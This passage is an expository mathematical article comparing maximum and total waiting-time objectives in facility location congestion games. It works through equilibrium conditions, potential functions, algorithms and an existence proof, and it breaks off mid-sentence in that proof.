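# Maximum versus Total Waiting Time: When Congestion Games Have Equilibria

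## Clients, waiting times and stable outcomes

A congestion game models players who share facilities that slow down as they fill up. The players might be drivers on a road network or shoppers choosing between stores with queues. Each player picks the facilities that suit her best given everyone else's choices, and her choice lengthens the waits of others who use them. Economists and computer scientists usually want to know whether such a game has a stable outcome, in which no player wants to change her choice. When players use several facilities at once, the answer can depend on whether a player cares about her longest wait or the sum of her waits.

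Suppose a client has 4 units of demand (her weight) and can reach two shops, A and B. Other clients have placed 2 units at B and none at A. A shop's load is the total weight placed on it, and in the simplest model its waiting time equals its load. If the client sends 3 units to A and 1 to B, both shops have a load of 3. If she sends 2.5 units to A and 1.5 to B, the loads are 2.5 and 3.5.

A client with the maximum objective minimises the longest waiting time among the facilities she uses. She prefers the first division because its longest wait is 3, compared with 3.5 in the second. A client with the total objective minimises the sum of the waiting times at her facilities, each multiplied by the weight she places there. She prefers the second division because its total is 2.5 × 2.5 + 1.5 × 3.5 = 11.5, compared with 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 12 in the first. Since her weight is fixed, this is equivalent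 to minimising the average wait per unit of her demand, so she accepts a longer wait for some units if enough others get through faster.

Write $\sigma_{ij}$ for the weight that client $i$ places on facility $j$, and $\ell_j$ for that facility's load. The two costs are then

$$\text{maximum: } \max_{j:\,\sigma_{ij}>0} \ell_j \qquad\qquad \text{total: } \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\ell_j .$$

Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Facility Location Games with Strategic Clients and Facilities*, had clients minimize their maximum waiting time. Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2022), in *Strategic Facility Location with Clients That Minimize Total Waiting Time*, had clients minimize their total waiting time instead. They compared this change to the one in scheduling from minimizing the makespan (the time when the last job finishes) to minimizing the sum of all finishing times.

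If a client puts all her weight on one facility $j$, her maximum cost is $\ell_j$ and her total cost is her weight times $\ell_j$. Her weight is constant, so both costs rank the facilities in the same order. Any real difference between the objectives must therefore come from clients who split their weight over two or more facilities.

### Pure equilibria and potential functions

A pure equilibrium is an outcome without randomisation in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Many games have none. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose one of two shops, and Ann wants to be in the same shop as Bob, but Bob wants to avoid her. In each of the four possible outcomes, one of them would rather switch shops, so they never settle.

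An improving move is a change of choice by one player that makes that player better off. A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of improving moves ends. A finite game with this property must have a pure equilibrium, because a sequence can only end where no player has an improving move. Players can reach an equilibrium from any starting point by making improving moves one at a time. The converse is false, since a game can have a pure equilibrium and still allow players who start elsewhere to cycle through improving moves without ever reaching it.

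The standard way to rule out cycles of improving moves is to find a potential function, a function of the whole outcome that changes in the same direction with every improving move. If the potential falls with each improving move, play can never return to an earlier outcome, so in a finite game it must stop. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that a finite game has a potential function exactly when it has the finite improvement property, meaning that every sequence of improving moves ends. Krogmann and colleagues use this equivalence for their own game. To see why the property guarantees a potential function, we can label each outcome with the length of the longest sequence of improving moves that starts there. Every improving move leads to an outcome with a smaller label, so the labels are a potential function.

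A potential function is exact if each move changes it by exactly the mover's gain or saving. A game can have a potential without having an exact one. *Congestion and Potential Games*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives a small example. One player chooses top or bottom, and the other chooses left or right. The payoffs (first player's, then second player's) are 1, 1 at top left; 3, 0 at top right; 0, 0 at bottom left; and 0, 1 at bottom right. Suppose the players start at top left and move down, right, up and then left, changing one player's choice at a time. The movers' payoffs change by −1, +1, +3 and +1, a total of 4. An exact potential would return to its starting value, so the changes would have to sum to zero. Since they don't, the game has no exact potential. But improving moves in this game never cycle, and they all eventually lead to top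 left. Assigning 0 to bottom left, 1 to bottom right, 2 to top right and 3 to top left gives a potential that rises with every improving move.

Congestion games owe much of their appeal to a result of Robert Rosenthal's from 1973. In his games each player uses some set of resources, the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player adds up the costs of the resources in her set. Every such game has an exact potential. Let $c_r(k)$ be what each user of resource $r$ pays when $k$ players use it, and let $n_r$ be the number who do. The potential is

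$$\Phi = \sum_r \big( c_r(1) + c_r(2) + \dots + c_r(n_r) \big).$$

In a small example, three players each choose one of two resources, A or B. The waiting time for each user of A is 2, 4 or 6 when one, two or three players choose it, and the waiting time for each user of B is 3, 5 or 7.

| Players on A | Players on B | Cost to each on A | Cost to each on B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |
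| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 7 | 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 |

If everyone starts on B, one player can move to A and reduce their waiting time from 7 to 2, which lowers the potential by the same amount, from 15 to 10. A second player can then move to A and reduce their waiting time from 5 to 4, which lowers the potential to 9. No player gains by moving after that, because a player on A would wait 5 on B instead of 4, and the player on B would wait 6 on A instead of 3. If everyone starts on A instead, one player moves to B and reduces their waiting time by 3, and the potential falls from 12 to 9.

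This is because a player who moves from A to B removes the last term of A's sum, which is her old cost, and adds a new last term to B's sum, which is her new cost. It doesn't matter which player moves, because the cost depends only on how many players are there. The potential is different from the players' combined cost. When one of the three players on A leaves, combined cost falls from 18 to 11. That drop of 7 includes the 2 saved by each of the two players who stay, whereas the potential changes only by the mover's own change in cost.

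Players in Rosenthal's model may use several resources at once and add up their costs, so adding up waiting times does not by itself prevent a stable outcome. His proof requires each player to count as one unit on every resource she uses. If clients have different weights, or choose how much weight to place on each resource, the cost of a resource no longer depends only on how many players use it, and the proof does not apply as written.

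### From Hotelling's Main Street to a two-stage game

The game in which the two objectives part company began as a model of shops. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, placed buyers evenly along a line, which he said might be a town's Main Street or a transcontinental railroad. Each buyer chose between two sellers by price plus the cost of carrying the goods home. Hotelling found that if one seller's location is fixed, the other does best to settle near it, on the side with more customers, although total transport costs would be lowest with the two shops at the quarter points of the street. (His formulas had the second seller stop a little short of the first, which he put down to a simplification in the model.)

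Later writers dropped prices from the model, so that each client goes to the nearest shop. Anthony Downs applied this version to political parties in 1957, and it is now called the Hotelling-Downs model. *From Hotelling to Load Balancing* (Feldotto, Lenzner and colleagues, 2019) states that it has stable placements for every number of shops except three. With three, the outer shops gain by closing in on the middle one until it has hardly any customers, and the middle one then moves outside one of them.

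Clients in the Hotelling–Downs model have no decision that depends on other clients. The nearest shop is the nearest shop, however long the queue. Kohlberg (1983), in *Equilibrium store locations when consumers minimize travel time plus waiting time*, changed that by letting clients mind the queue as well as the walk. Feldotto and colleagues write a client's cost in his model as

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{distance} + \alpha\cdot\text{load},$$

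with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ clients go to the nearest shop, and at $\alpha = 1$ they go to the least crowded one.

Stable placements are scarce in between. Kohlberg claimed that none exist for more than two shops. Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen (2015), in *Waiting in the queue on Hotelling's Main Street*, pointed out that he had assumed no two shops would share a location, and they found equilibria in which two do. In their version, each client minimizes the distance plus $a$ times the shop's market share. With four identical shops, a stable placement exists only if $a$ is zero or at least $2(2+\sqrt5)$, about 8.5. At $a = 9$, two shops share the midpoint of the street and the other two are 5/19 of its length from opposite ends. With six shops, the threshold rises to nearly 30. For the small odd numbers of identical shops that they studied, Peters and colleagues found no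 stable placement when clients mind waiting.

This instability comes from the shops, not the clients. Feldotto and colleagues show that, for any fixed set of shop locations, the clients' choices in the second stage of the game have a potential function much like Rosenthal's. It adds up the distances that clients travel, weighted by $1-\alpha$, and half the square of each shop's load, weighted by $\alpha$. The sum 1 + 2 + … + $\ell$ becomes this half square when each client is negligibly small. The clients therefore always settle down once the shops' locations are fixed, but the shops may keep moving.

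Kohlberg's clients each visit one shop, so the distinction between maximum and total waiting time doesn't matter for them. It matters in the game of Krogmann and colleagues, which replaces the street with a network and lets each client divide her demand among shops. The network is a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) with one-way links (edges) between some of them. Each vertex has a client with a given weight, who can shop only at her own vertex and at those that an edge from hers points to. Distance otherwise plays no part. To defend the idea that clients respond to queues, Krogmann (2024) notes in *Two-Sided Facility Location Games* that Google Maps already tells people how busy a place is at each hour of the day.

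Play runs as follows.

1. Each of $k$ facilities chooses a vertex. Any number of facilities may share one. They all offer the same service at the same price.
2. Each client who can reach at least one facility divides her whole weight among the facilities she can reach. A client who can reach none places nothing.
3. Each facility earns its load, and its load is also the waiting time that its clients face.

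Facilities thus seek the high loads that clients try to avoid. A facility choosing a vertex has to predict how clients everywhere will rearrange their demand in response, sometimes substantially. In an example with the maximum objective from Krogmann and colleagues, four facilities share clients with a combined weight of 6. One facility has a load of 2 and the other three have 4/3 each. If one of the three moves to the busiest facility's vertex, clients across the network redivide their demand and all four facilities end up with 3/2. The mover gains, and no facility can then do better by moving. A facility that expected only to halve the busiest facility's load would have predicted a load of 1 for itself and stayed put.

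The definition of stability has to account for this foresight. A client equilibrium is a pure equilibrium among the clients for a fixed placement of facilities. A subgame perfect equilibrium consists of a placement and a plan for how clients would respond to every possible placement. The plan must give a client equilibrium for every placement, including those that never occur. In addition, no facility can raise its load by moving to another vertex, given how clients would respond to the move.

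Without the first condition, almost anything would count as stable. Peters and colleagues give an example on Hotelling's street with two firms, one at 1/2 whose customers never wait and one at 2/3 whose customers do. Suppose all customers plan to go to the other firm if either one moves. Neither firm then moves, because it would lose all its customers, and so the customers never have to act on the plan. But if the second firm did move, customers next door to it would be better off shopping there than walking to its rival, so they would not carry out the plan. Peters and colleagues observe that threats of this kind can make any placement stable. Subgame perfection rules them out because it requires the clients' response to be in their own interest wherever the facilities go.

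In 2022, Krogmann and colleagues changed only what each client minimises, keeping the graph, the clients' reach and the facilities' aims the same. The game always has a subgame perfect equilibrium when clients minimise their maximum waiting time, but some instances have none when clients minimise their total waiting time. Krogmann later called this result "quite surprising" given how little of the model had changed.

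## How clients divide their demand under each objective

Suppose the facilities have fixed their locations, so only the clients still have choices to make. Let $r_j$ be the weight that clients other than $i$ have placed on facility $j$. If client $i$ adds $\sigma_{ij}$, the load becomes $\ell_j = r_j + \sigma_{ij}$. The numbers $r_j$ are all she needs to know about the other clients.

### What each client equalises

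Suppose a client with the maximum objective has a longest wait of 6, and another facility she can reach has a load of 5. If she moves a small enough amount of weight from every facility where she waits 6 to the one with a load of 5, her longest wait drops below 6. She can therefore improve her division whenever she uses a facility that is busier than another she can reach.

If every facility she uses already has the lowest load in her reach, $L$, she has nothing to gain. The facilities she avoids have a load of at least $L$ without her, and among those she uses, taking weight off one means pushing another above $L$. The equilibrium condition for the maximum objective is therefore

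$$\sigma_{ij} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_j \le \ell_q \quad \text{for every facility } q \text{ in her reach.}$$

Her demand spreads like water poured into connected tanks with floors at heights $r_j$. The water settles at one level, and any tank whose floor is above it stays dry.

A client with the total objective has to count her own effect on the queue. If she adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to facility $j$, the new units wait about $\ell_j$ each, which costs her $\varepsilon \ell_j$. They also lengthen the wait of the $\sigma_{ij}$ units she already has there by $\varepsilon$ each, which costs her another $\varepsilon \sigma_{ij}$. Her marginal cost at the facility is thus $\ell_j + \sigma_{ij}$, the load plus her own weight. She keeps shifting weight to wherever this is lowest, until

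$$\sigma_{ij} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_j + \sigma_{ij} \le \ell_q + \sigma_{iq} \quad \text{for every facility } q \text{ in her reach.}$$

Load plus her own weight is therefore equal at every facility a client uses. Her sum doesn't include the delay she causes other clients. Krogmann and colleagues derived this condition for their 2022 game. Harks and Timmermans (2016), in *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, give the version for a facility whose delay is $a$ times its load plus a constant $b$, where the marginal cost is $a(\ell_j + \sigma_{ij}) + b$.

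Suppose that a client of weight 7 can reach shops A and B, a client of weight 2 can reach only A, and a client of weight 1 can reach only B. Under the maximum objective, the client of weight 7 sends 3 units to A and 4 to B, which makes both loads 5. Her total waiting time is then 7 × 5 = 35.

With the total objective, she would move some weight from B to A, because her marginal cost at the split of 3 and 4 is 5 + 3 = 8 at A and 5 + 4 = 9 at B. She stops at 3.25 and 3.75, where both marginal costs are 8.5. The loads are then 5.25 and 4.75, and her total cost is 3.25 × 5.25 + 3.75 × 4.75 = 34.875. She moves towards the shop with more of other people's demand because she has fewer units of her own there to slow down.

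Whenever a client uses two facilities and the others have placed $d$ more units on one than on the other, she divides her demand so that the final loads are equal under the maximum objective and differ by $d/2$ under the total objective. That gap of $d/2$ is 0.5 here, where $d = 1$, and it was 1 in the earlier example with 4 units and other loads of 0 and 2.

A client with the maximum objective uses the busier facility only if her weight exceeds $d$, while a client with the total objective uses it if her weight exceeds $d/2$. For example, suppose the loads from other clients are 2 and 0, and a client has 1.5 units to place. With the maximum objective, she puts everything on the empty facility. With the total objective, she sends a quarter of a unit to the busier one because this lowers her total from 2.25 to 2.125, even though the loads are then 2.25 on the busier facility and 1.25 on the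 other.

### The maximum objective and the sum of squared loads

So far each client has reacted to fixed choices by the others. In an equilibrium, all of the conditions must hold together. For the maximum objective, Krogmann and colleagues proved that this is always possible by looking at the sum of squared loads,

$$\sum_j \ell_j^2 ,$$

and asking which division of everyone's demand makes it smallest. Some division does, because the sum varies continuously and the set of possible divisions is closed and bounded. Now suppose that at the minimum some client had weight on a facility with a load of 6 and could also reach one with a load of 5. If she moved 0.1 units across, the two squares would go from 36 + 25 = 61 to 34.81 + 26.01 = 60.82, so the sum wasn't at its minimum after all. At the minimum, then, every client uses only the least loaded facilities in her reach, which is the equilibrium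 condition.

Conversely, every equilibrium minimises the sum of squares. The sum is convex, so if no small shift of weight from a given division can lower it, that division minimises it over all divisions.

All minimisers have the same loads. Suppose two of them had different loads. Each client could average her two splits, so the division halfway between them would also be possible. Each load would then be the average of its values in the two minimisers. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless the numbers are equal, so the halfway division would have a sum below the minimum, which is impossible.

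Clients' splits can vary even when the facilities' loads do not. Suppose two clients of weight 2 can both reach two facilities. Each client could send all her demand to a different facility, or each could put one unit on both. Both facilities have a load of 2 either way, and neither client can shorten her longest wait. A facility's payoff is its load, regardless of which clients contribute to it, so the choice of split doesn't affect the first stage of the game.

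The sum of squared loads is also the combined waiting time of all units of demand, since each of the $\ell_j$ units at facility $j$ waits $\ell_j$. Clients who each minimise their own longest wait end up with the lowest combined waiting time that any division could give.

### Finding the loads

Krogmann and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the equilibrium loads for the maximum objective by picking out the least busy facilities first. The highest average load a group of facilities could have is the total weight of all clients who can reach at least one of them, divided by the number of facilities in the group. Krogmann and colleagues call a group with the smallest such ratio a minimum neighbourhood set.

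In equilibrium, every facility in a minimum neighbourhood set has load $\rho$, the smallest ratio. Let $T$ be the set of facilities with the lowest load in an equilibrium, and suppose that load is below $\rho$. The total load on $T$ is then less than $\rho|T|$. The clients who can reach $T$ have a total weight of at least $\rho|T|$, so one of them must have placed some weight at a busier facility outside $T$. She would rather move it into $T$, which contradicts equilibrium, so no facility has a load below $\rho$. The facilities in a minimum neighbourhood set also can't average more than $\rho$, because the clients who can reach them have a total weight of only $\rho$ per facility, so each has a load of exactly $\rho$.

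This also means the clients who can reach the set place all their weight inside it. The algorithm can record the load, delete those facilities and clients, and repeat with the rest.

A small example has three facilities, A, B and C. A client of weight 1 can reach only A, one of weight 3 can reach A and B, one of weight 10 can reach B and C, and one of weight 2 can reach only C.

| Group | Weight of clients who can reach it | Ratio |
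|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 13 | 13 |
| C | 12 | 12 |
| A, B | 14 | 7 |
| A, C | 16 | 8 |
| B, C | 15 | 7.5 |
| A, B, C | 16 | 5.33 |

A by itself has the smallest ratio. Its load is 4, and the clients of weight 1 and 3 place all their demand there. Without those two clients, the ratio is 10 for B, 12 for C and 12/2 = 6 for the pair, so B and C each have a load of 6. The client of weight 10 puts 6 units on B and 4 on C. The client of weight 3 could have used B, but she would wait 6 there instead of 4 at A.

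A table like this quickly becomes impractical, since $k$ facilities form $2^k - 1$ groups. Krogmann and colleagues instead treat demand as a flow through pipes. A pipe runs from a common source to each client, with a capacity equal to her weight. More pipes run from each client to every facility in her reach, and each facility has an outlet of the same capacity $c$ to a common drain.

If the largest possible flow fills every outlet, every group of facilities can draw at least $c$ per member, so $c$ is at most $\rho$. Otherwise, $c$ is greater than $\rho$. In the example, the two clients who can reach A have 4 units in total and the other clients can supply B and C, so a capacity of 4 works but 5 is too large.

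When the weights are whole numbers, the algorithm needs to test only a limited number of capacities. In an equilibrium, two facilities that share a client's demand have equal loads. Facilities linked by shared clients, directly or through a chain, therefore divide a whole number of units equally, so each load is a whole number divided by a whole number no larger than $k$. The algorithm uses binary search on the sorted list of these fractions to find $\rho$, the largest capacity that fills every outlet.

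It then identifies the facilities in the set by removing the limit on one outlet at a time and checking whether more can flow. In the example, removing the limit on A's outlet does not increase the flow, because A's clients have no demand left, so A is in the set. Removing the limit on B's outlet lets the client of weight 10 send more, so B is not in the set.

With $n$ clients of combined weight $W$, the whole procedure takes a number of steps at most proportional to $\log(Wk)\,nk^2(n+k)$. The flows through the pipes from clients to facilities also give a client equilibrium, including how each client splits its demand. A facility has only $n$ possible locations, so it can compute its load at each one and choose the best in a reasonable time.

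### Why the sum of squares is not a potential

When a client with the maximum objective makes an improving move, the sum of squared loads can increase. Suppose a single client of weight 20 is the only user of three facilities and changes the loads from (10, 9, 1) to (9.9, 9.9, 0.2). The move is an improvement for her because her longest wait falls from 10 to 9.9, but the sum of squares rises from 182 to 196.06.

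Her best division would have put 20/3 on each facility, lowering the sum of squares to about 133. A client who moves straight to her best division always lowers this sum, because that division also minimises it when the other clients stay put. The sum can rise only when a move shortens her longest wait slightly while making the rest of her division more uneven.

A list of all the loads, sorted from highest to lowest, is a better measure of progress. When a client shortens her longest wait from $L$, at least one facility with a load of $L$ drops below $L$, and no facility rises to $L$ or above. So the first entry that changes in the sorted list gets smaller. In the example, that entry falls from 10 to 9.9.

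Even with a potential function, the clients don't have the finite improvement property, because a client can divide her weight in infinitely many ways. A client with 2 units and two empty facilities could start with loads of 2 and 0, then move to 1.5 and 0.5, then to 1.25 and 0.75, and so on forever, gaining each time under either objective. The existence of an equilibrium must therefore be shown another way, such as by minimizing the sum of squares.

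### Existence, uniqueness and computation for the total objective

When clients minimise their total waiting time, the client stage is an atomic splittable congestion game, a much-studied type of game in which each player controls a noticeable amount of demand ("atomic") and may divide it ("splittable"). Krogmann and colleagues used results about these games to show that every placement of the facilities has a unique client equilibrium, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size).

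The proof that an equilibrium exists uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. A client can't have two different best divisions, because the one halfway between them would be better than both. Her best division also changes continuously as the others change theirs. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some outcome stays the same when every client's division is replaced with her best reply to that outcome. In that outcome, every client is already doing the best she can given the others' divisions.

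Games in this family can have more than one equilibrium. In *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues studied players who route traffic through a network and minimise its average delay. They found that some networks have several equilibria, even though all players on a link face the same delay. They also identified the networks that never have more than one, whatever the players' demands and routes, provided the delays meet mild conditions. These include the simplest networks, where the alternative routes share no links. A client's choice among facilities has this structure, so Krogmann and colleagues applied the theorem from the 2015 journal version, *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*. Because each client can reach only some facilities, they set her delay at the others so high that she would never use them.

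For side-by-side facilities, the main step in proving uniqueness is by contradiction. Suppose there were two equilibria. Then some client must place less demand on a facility A and more on a facility B in the second equilibrium than in the first, while A's load has not risen and B's has not fallen. (If some loads have risen, some client must have moved demand to those facilities from others. If no load has changed, any client whose split differs will do.) Her marginal cost is therefore lower at A and higher at B than it was in the first equilibrium. She used A in the first equilibrium, so her marginal cost then was no higher at A than at B. In the second, it must be strictly lower at A than at B, yet she uses B, which contradicts the equilibrium condition.

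Krogmann and colleagues used Harks and Timmermans' algorithm to compute the equilibrium. The hard part is finding which facilities each client uses. Once these are known, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly.

Harks and Timmermans determine which facilities each client uses when she can divide her demand freely. They first require clients to move demand in large packets of a fixed size, and find an equilibrium. They then halve the packet size and repair the equilibrium with a limited number of single-packet moves, repeating this step until the packets are small enough to identify those facilities.

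The best split for the client of weight 7 depends on packet size. With one-unit packets, she sends 3 to A and 4 to B, because sending 4 to A and 3 to B would raise her total from 35 to 36. With half-unit packets, she can also send 3.5 to each for a total of 35, so she is indifferent between the two splits. With quarter-unit packets, she can send 3.25 to A and 3.75 to B, which is the exact optimum.

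The guaranteed running time is polynomial but large. With $n$ clients and $m$ facilities, it includes a term proportional to $n^2m^{14}$ times a logarithm. Harks and Timmermans designed their algorithm for a harder problem, in which players can experience different delays at the same facility. In the two-stage game, all clients at a given facility wait equally long, which allows a shorter derivation of all three results.

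### An exact potential for the total objective

Consider half the sum of squared loads plus half the sum of squared individual placements:

$$\Phi = \frac12 \sum_j \ell_j^2 + \frac12 \sum_i \sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 .$$

To check that this is an exact potential, collect the terms at facility $j$ that contain client $i$'s weight. They are

$$\tfrac12 (r_j + \sigma_{ij})^2 + \tfrac12 \sigma_{ij}^2 = \tfrac12 r_j^2 + \sigma_{ij}(r_j + \sigma_{ij}).$$

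The last term is her weight at the facility times its waiting time, which is her cost there. The term $\tfrac12 r_j^2$ and the other clients' squared placements stay the same when she moves her demand, so $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as her total cost.

In the 7-unit example, $\Phi$ is ½(25 + 25) + ½(9 + 16 + 4 + 1) = 40 when the large client sends 3 units to A and 4 to B. If she sends 3.25 to A and 3.75 to B instead, $\Phi$ falls to 39.875, and the decrease of 0.125 is her saving. Her move raises the half-sum of squared loads by 0.0625 but lowers the half-sum of squared placements by 0.1875.

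$\Phi$ is continuous, so it has a minimum. That minimum is an equilibrium, because any move that lowered a client's cost would also lower $\Phi$. Conversely, every equilibrium is a minimum, because $\Phi$ is convex and each client's reach and weight restrict only her own placements. The squared placements make $\Phi$ strictly convex in the splits as well as in the loads, so it has only one minimum, and the equilibrium is unique. For example, two clients of weight 2 who share two facilities now have a single equilibrium, in which each client places one unit at each facility. If each client had a facility to herself, either could cut her total from 4 to 3.5 by moving half a unit to the other facility.

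Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, published this potential in a more general form. Their players are freight companies that send goods through a network, where the delay on each link is a constant plus a multiple of the flow. Their model already covers limited reach, since a company's routes can pass through some links and not others. With delays equal to loads, their function reduces to $\Phi$. They too used strict convexity to prove uniqueness, and noted that standard methods for convex minimisation can approximate the equilibrium in polynomial time. They thought it might be impossible to compute the equilibrium exactly because it could involve irrational numbers. Harks and Timmermans' linear equations show that the equilibrium is rational when the facilities are side by side and the inputs are rational.

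The potential depends on delays growing linearly. One more unit from client $k$ then raises client $i$'s marginal cost by 1, and vice versa. An exact potential needs this symmetry, and nonlinear delays break it whenever the two clients have different weights at the facility. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, notes that potentials generally do not exist even for quadratic delays.

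Uniqueness holds more broadly. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, November 2026) settled an open question by proving it for any smooth, convex and strictly increasing delays, even if these differ between clients. The result covers clients who choose freely among the facilities in their reach, as well as clients who face certain limits on how much demand they may place on each group of facilities. For straight-line delays with rational coefficients and whole-number limits, the paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the exact equilibrium.

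Clients as a group generally wait longer under the total objective than under the maximum objective. Their combined waiting time is the sum of squared loads, which the maximum objective minimises. In the 7-unit example, switching to the total objective raises this sum from 50 to 50.125. The large client waits 0.125 less and the client of weight 1 waits 0.25 less, but the client of weight 2 waits 0.5 more.

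In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, two companies ship 2 and 3 units over three routes, one of which they share. The combined delay would be 10 if every small unit chose its own quickest route. It is about 10.47 when each company minimises its own total delay, because both put too much on the shared route. Cominetti and colleagues also prove that, with $K$ players and straight-line delays, the combined delay is at most $(3K+1)/(2K+2)$ times the minimum, a factor that stays below 1.5 for any $K$.

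### One parameter for both objectives

The two equilibrium conditions differ only in whether a client adds her own weight to the load. We can put a number $t \ge 0$ on how much she counts the delay she causes herself, and have her equalise

$$\ell_j + t\,\sigma_{ij}$$

across the facilities she uses, with no lower value elsewhere in her reach. Setting $t = 0$ gives the condition for the maximum objective, and $t = 1$ gives the condition for the total objective. The table shows what the client of weight 7 does for several values.

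| $t$ | Units at A | Units at B | Load at A | Load at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3.17 | 3.83 | 5.17 | 4.83 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 3.625 | 5.375 | 4.625 |
| very large | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A client who uses two facilities removes a fraction $1/(1+t)$ of the gap that the other clients have left between the two. As $t$ grows, she responds less to the other clients and keeps her own placements closer to equal. In the limit, she splits her weight evenly among all the facilities in her reach, regardless of their queues. Krogmann and colleagues also study clients who follow this rule.

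When $t = 1/n$, each client behaves as if it were split into $n$ equal parts, each independently minimising its own total waiting time. All the parts of one client behave alike, since otherwise swapping two of them would produce a second equilibrium. If the parts together place $\sigma_{ij}$ on a facility, each has $\sigma_{ij}/n$ there, so each equalises the load plus $\sigma_{ij}/n$, which is the condition for $t = 1/n$. In the row for $t = 1/2$, the client of weight 7 has split into two independent halves. The smaller clients are unchanged because they have only one facility each.

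As the parts get smaller, $t$ falls to 0, and the clients act like many small shoppers who each look for the shortest queue. Traffic researchers call the result a Wardrop equilibrium. Cominetti and colleagues credit Haurie and Marcotte with proving in 1985 that equilibria among large players approach it as the players lose their influence. A client who minimises her longest wait therefore produces the same loads as many small shoppers with the same combined demand and reach.

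Economists use a similar parameter to model whether firms account for their effect on prices. *Calibration algorithm for spatial partial equilibrium models with conjectural variations* (2015) multiplies the effect of a trader's own sales on the price by a "market power parameter". At 0 the trader takes the price as given, and at 1 she accounts for her full effect on it. The similarity has a formal basis, since Harks and Timmermans show how to turn a model of firms competing across several markets into an atomic splittable congestion game with the same equilibria.

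The equilibria for any $t$ are the minimisers of

$$\Phi_t = \frac12 \sum_j \ell_j^2 + \frac{t}{2} \sum_i \sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 .$$

At $t = 1$ this function is the exact potential for the total objective. At $t = 0$ it is half the sum of squared loads, which identifies the equilibria for the maximum objective, although an improving move does not always lower it. Cominetti and colleagues have a version for networks shared by large players and crowds of small ones. It includes the squared placements of the large players only, so the large players have $t = 1$ and the small ones have $t = 0$.

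For every $t \ge 0$, $\Phi_t$ has a minimum, and all of its minimisers give the same loads. The clients can therefore reach a stable division under either objective for any placement of the facilities, and each facility can predict its load from the placement alone. If the two-stage game has no subgame perfect equilibrium, the cause must be how these loads change when a facility moves.

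## Choosing locations when clients minimise their maximum waiting time

Suppose that facilities relocate one at a time, each only when the move raises its load, and that clients reach a new client equilibrium after every relocation. Krogmann and colleagues proved in 2021 that these relocations must eventually stop when clients minimise their maximum waiting time, so the facilities' game has the finite improvement property. This property covers only the facilities' moves, since clients who adjust their splits bit by bit can go on forever.

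The placement where the facilities stop moving is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. For each placement, the clients can play any client equilibrium, since all of them produce the same loads. Every instance of the game therefore has a subgame perfect equilibrium, whatever the network, the weights and the number of facilities.

It isn't obvious that the relocations end, because a move can reduce other facilities' loads by more than the mover gains. Suppose vertices a, b and c have clients of weight 6, 6 and 9 respectively, with edges from a to b and from b to c. A fourth vertex, d, has a client of weight 4 and no edges. The facilities are at b, c and d. The client at a can use only b, and the client at c only c. The client at b places 4.5 units at b and 1.5 at c, so both facilities have a load of 10.5. The facility at d has a load of 4.

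If the facility at d moves to a, the client at a gives it all 6 of her units. The client at b then moves her 1.5 units from c back to b, because b is now less busy. The loads become 6 at a, 6 at b and 9 at c. The facility that moved gains 2 units, while the other two lose 6 between them. The facility at c loses 1.5 units even though no client can reach both a and c.

Krogmann and colleagues proved a lemma that limits losses like these. Without a limit, a facility might respond to its loss with a move that hurt the first mover just as badly, and the two could keep relocating in response to each other.

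### How far another facility can fall

When a facility gains load by moving, any facility that loses load still ends up with at least as much as the mover. In the example, the mover ends up with a load of 6, and the two facilities that lose load end up with 6 and 9.

To prove this, let $p$ be the mover, and let $\ell_j$ and $\ell'_j$ be facility $j$'s loads before and after the move. The clients are in equilibrium both before and after the move. Among the facilities that lost load, let $Q$ be the group with the lowest new load, and call that load $m$. The mover gained load, so it isn't in $Q$.

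1. The facilities in $Q$ haven't moved, so the same clients can reach them as before. Their combined load has fallen, so some client now places less weight on $Q$ as a whole.
2. She still has to place her whole weight somewhere. She has therefore taken weight off some facility $r$ in $Q$ and added weight at some facility $s$ outside $Q$.
3. She now uses $s$, although she could use $r$. Under the maximum objective, this means $s$ is no busier than $r$, so $\ell'_s \le \ell'_r = m$.
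4. Suppose $s$ is not the mover. Then she could also reach $s$ before the move, when she had weight at $r$, so $r$ was no busier than $s$ at that time. Since $r$ has lost load, $$\ell'_s \le \ell'_r < \ell_r \le \ell_s .$$ Facility $s$ has therefore lost load too, and its new load is at most $m$. That would put it in $Q$, but she moved her weight to a facility outside $Q$.
5. So $s$ must be the mover, and step 3 gives $\ell'_p \le m$. Every facility that lost load has at least $m$, which is at least the mover's new load.

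In the example, $Q$ contains only the facility at b. The client at a moved 6 units of load from that facility to the mover. The facility at c also lost load, but it lost it to the facility at b, and its load remained higher than b's.

(In the third step, the written proof by Krogmann and colleagues compares the new load of $s$ with the old load of $r$. The contradiction needs the comparison with the new load of $r$, which follows from the same equilibrium condition.)

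The proof uses the maximum objective in steps 3 and 4, where a client's choice between two facilities shows which of them has the lower load. This works because all the facilities a client uses have equal waiting times, and no facility in her reach has a shorter one. A client with the total objective compares loads plus her own weight at each facility, so step 3 would only give

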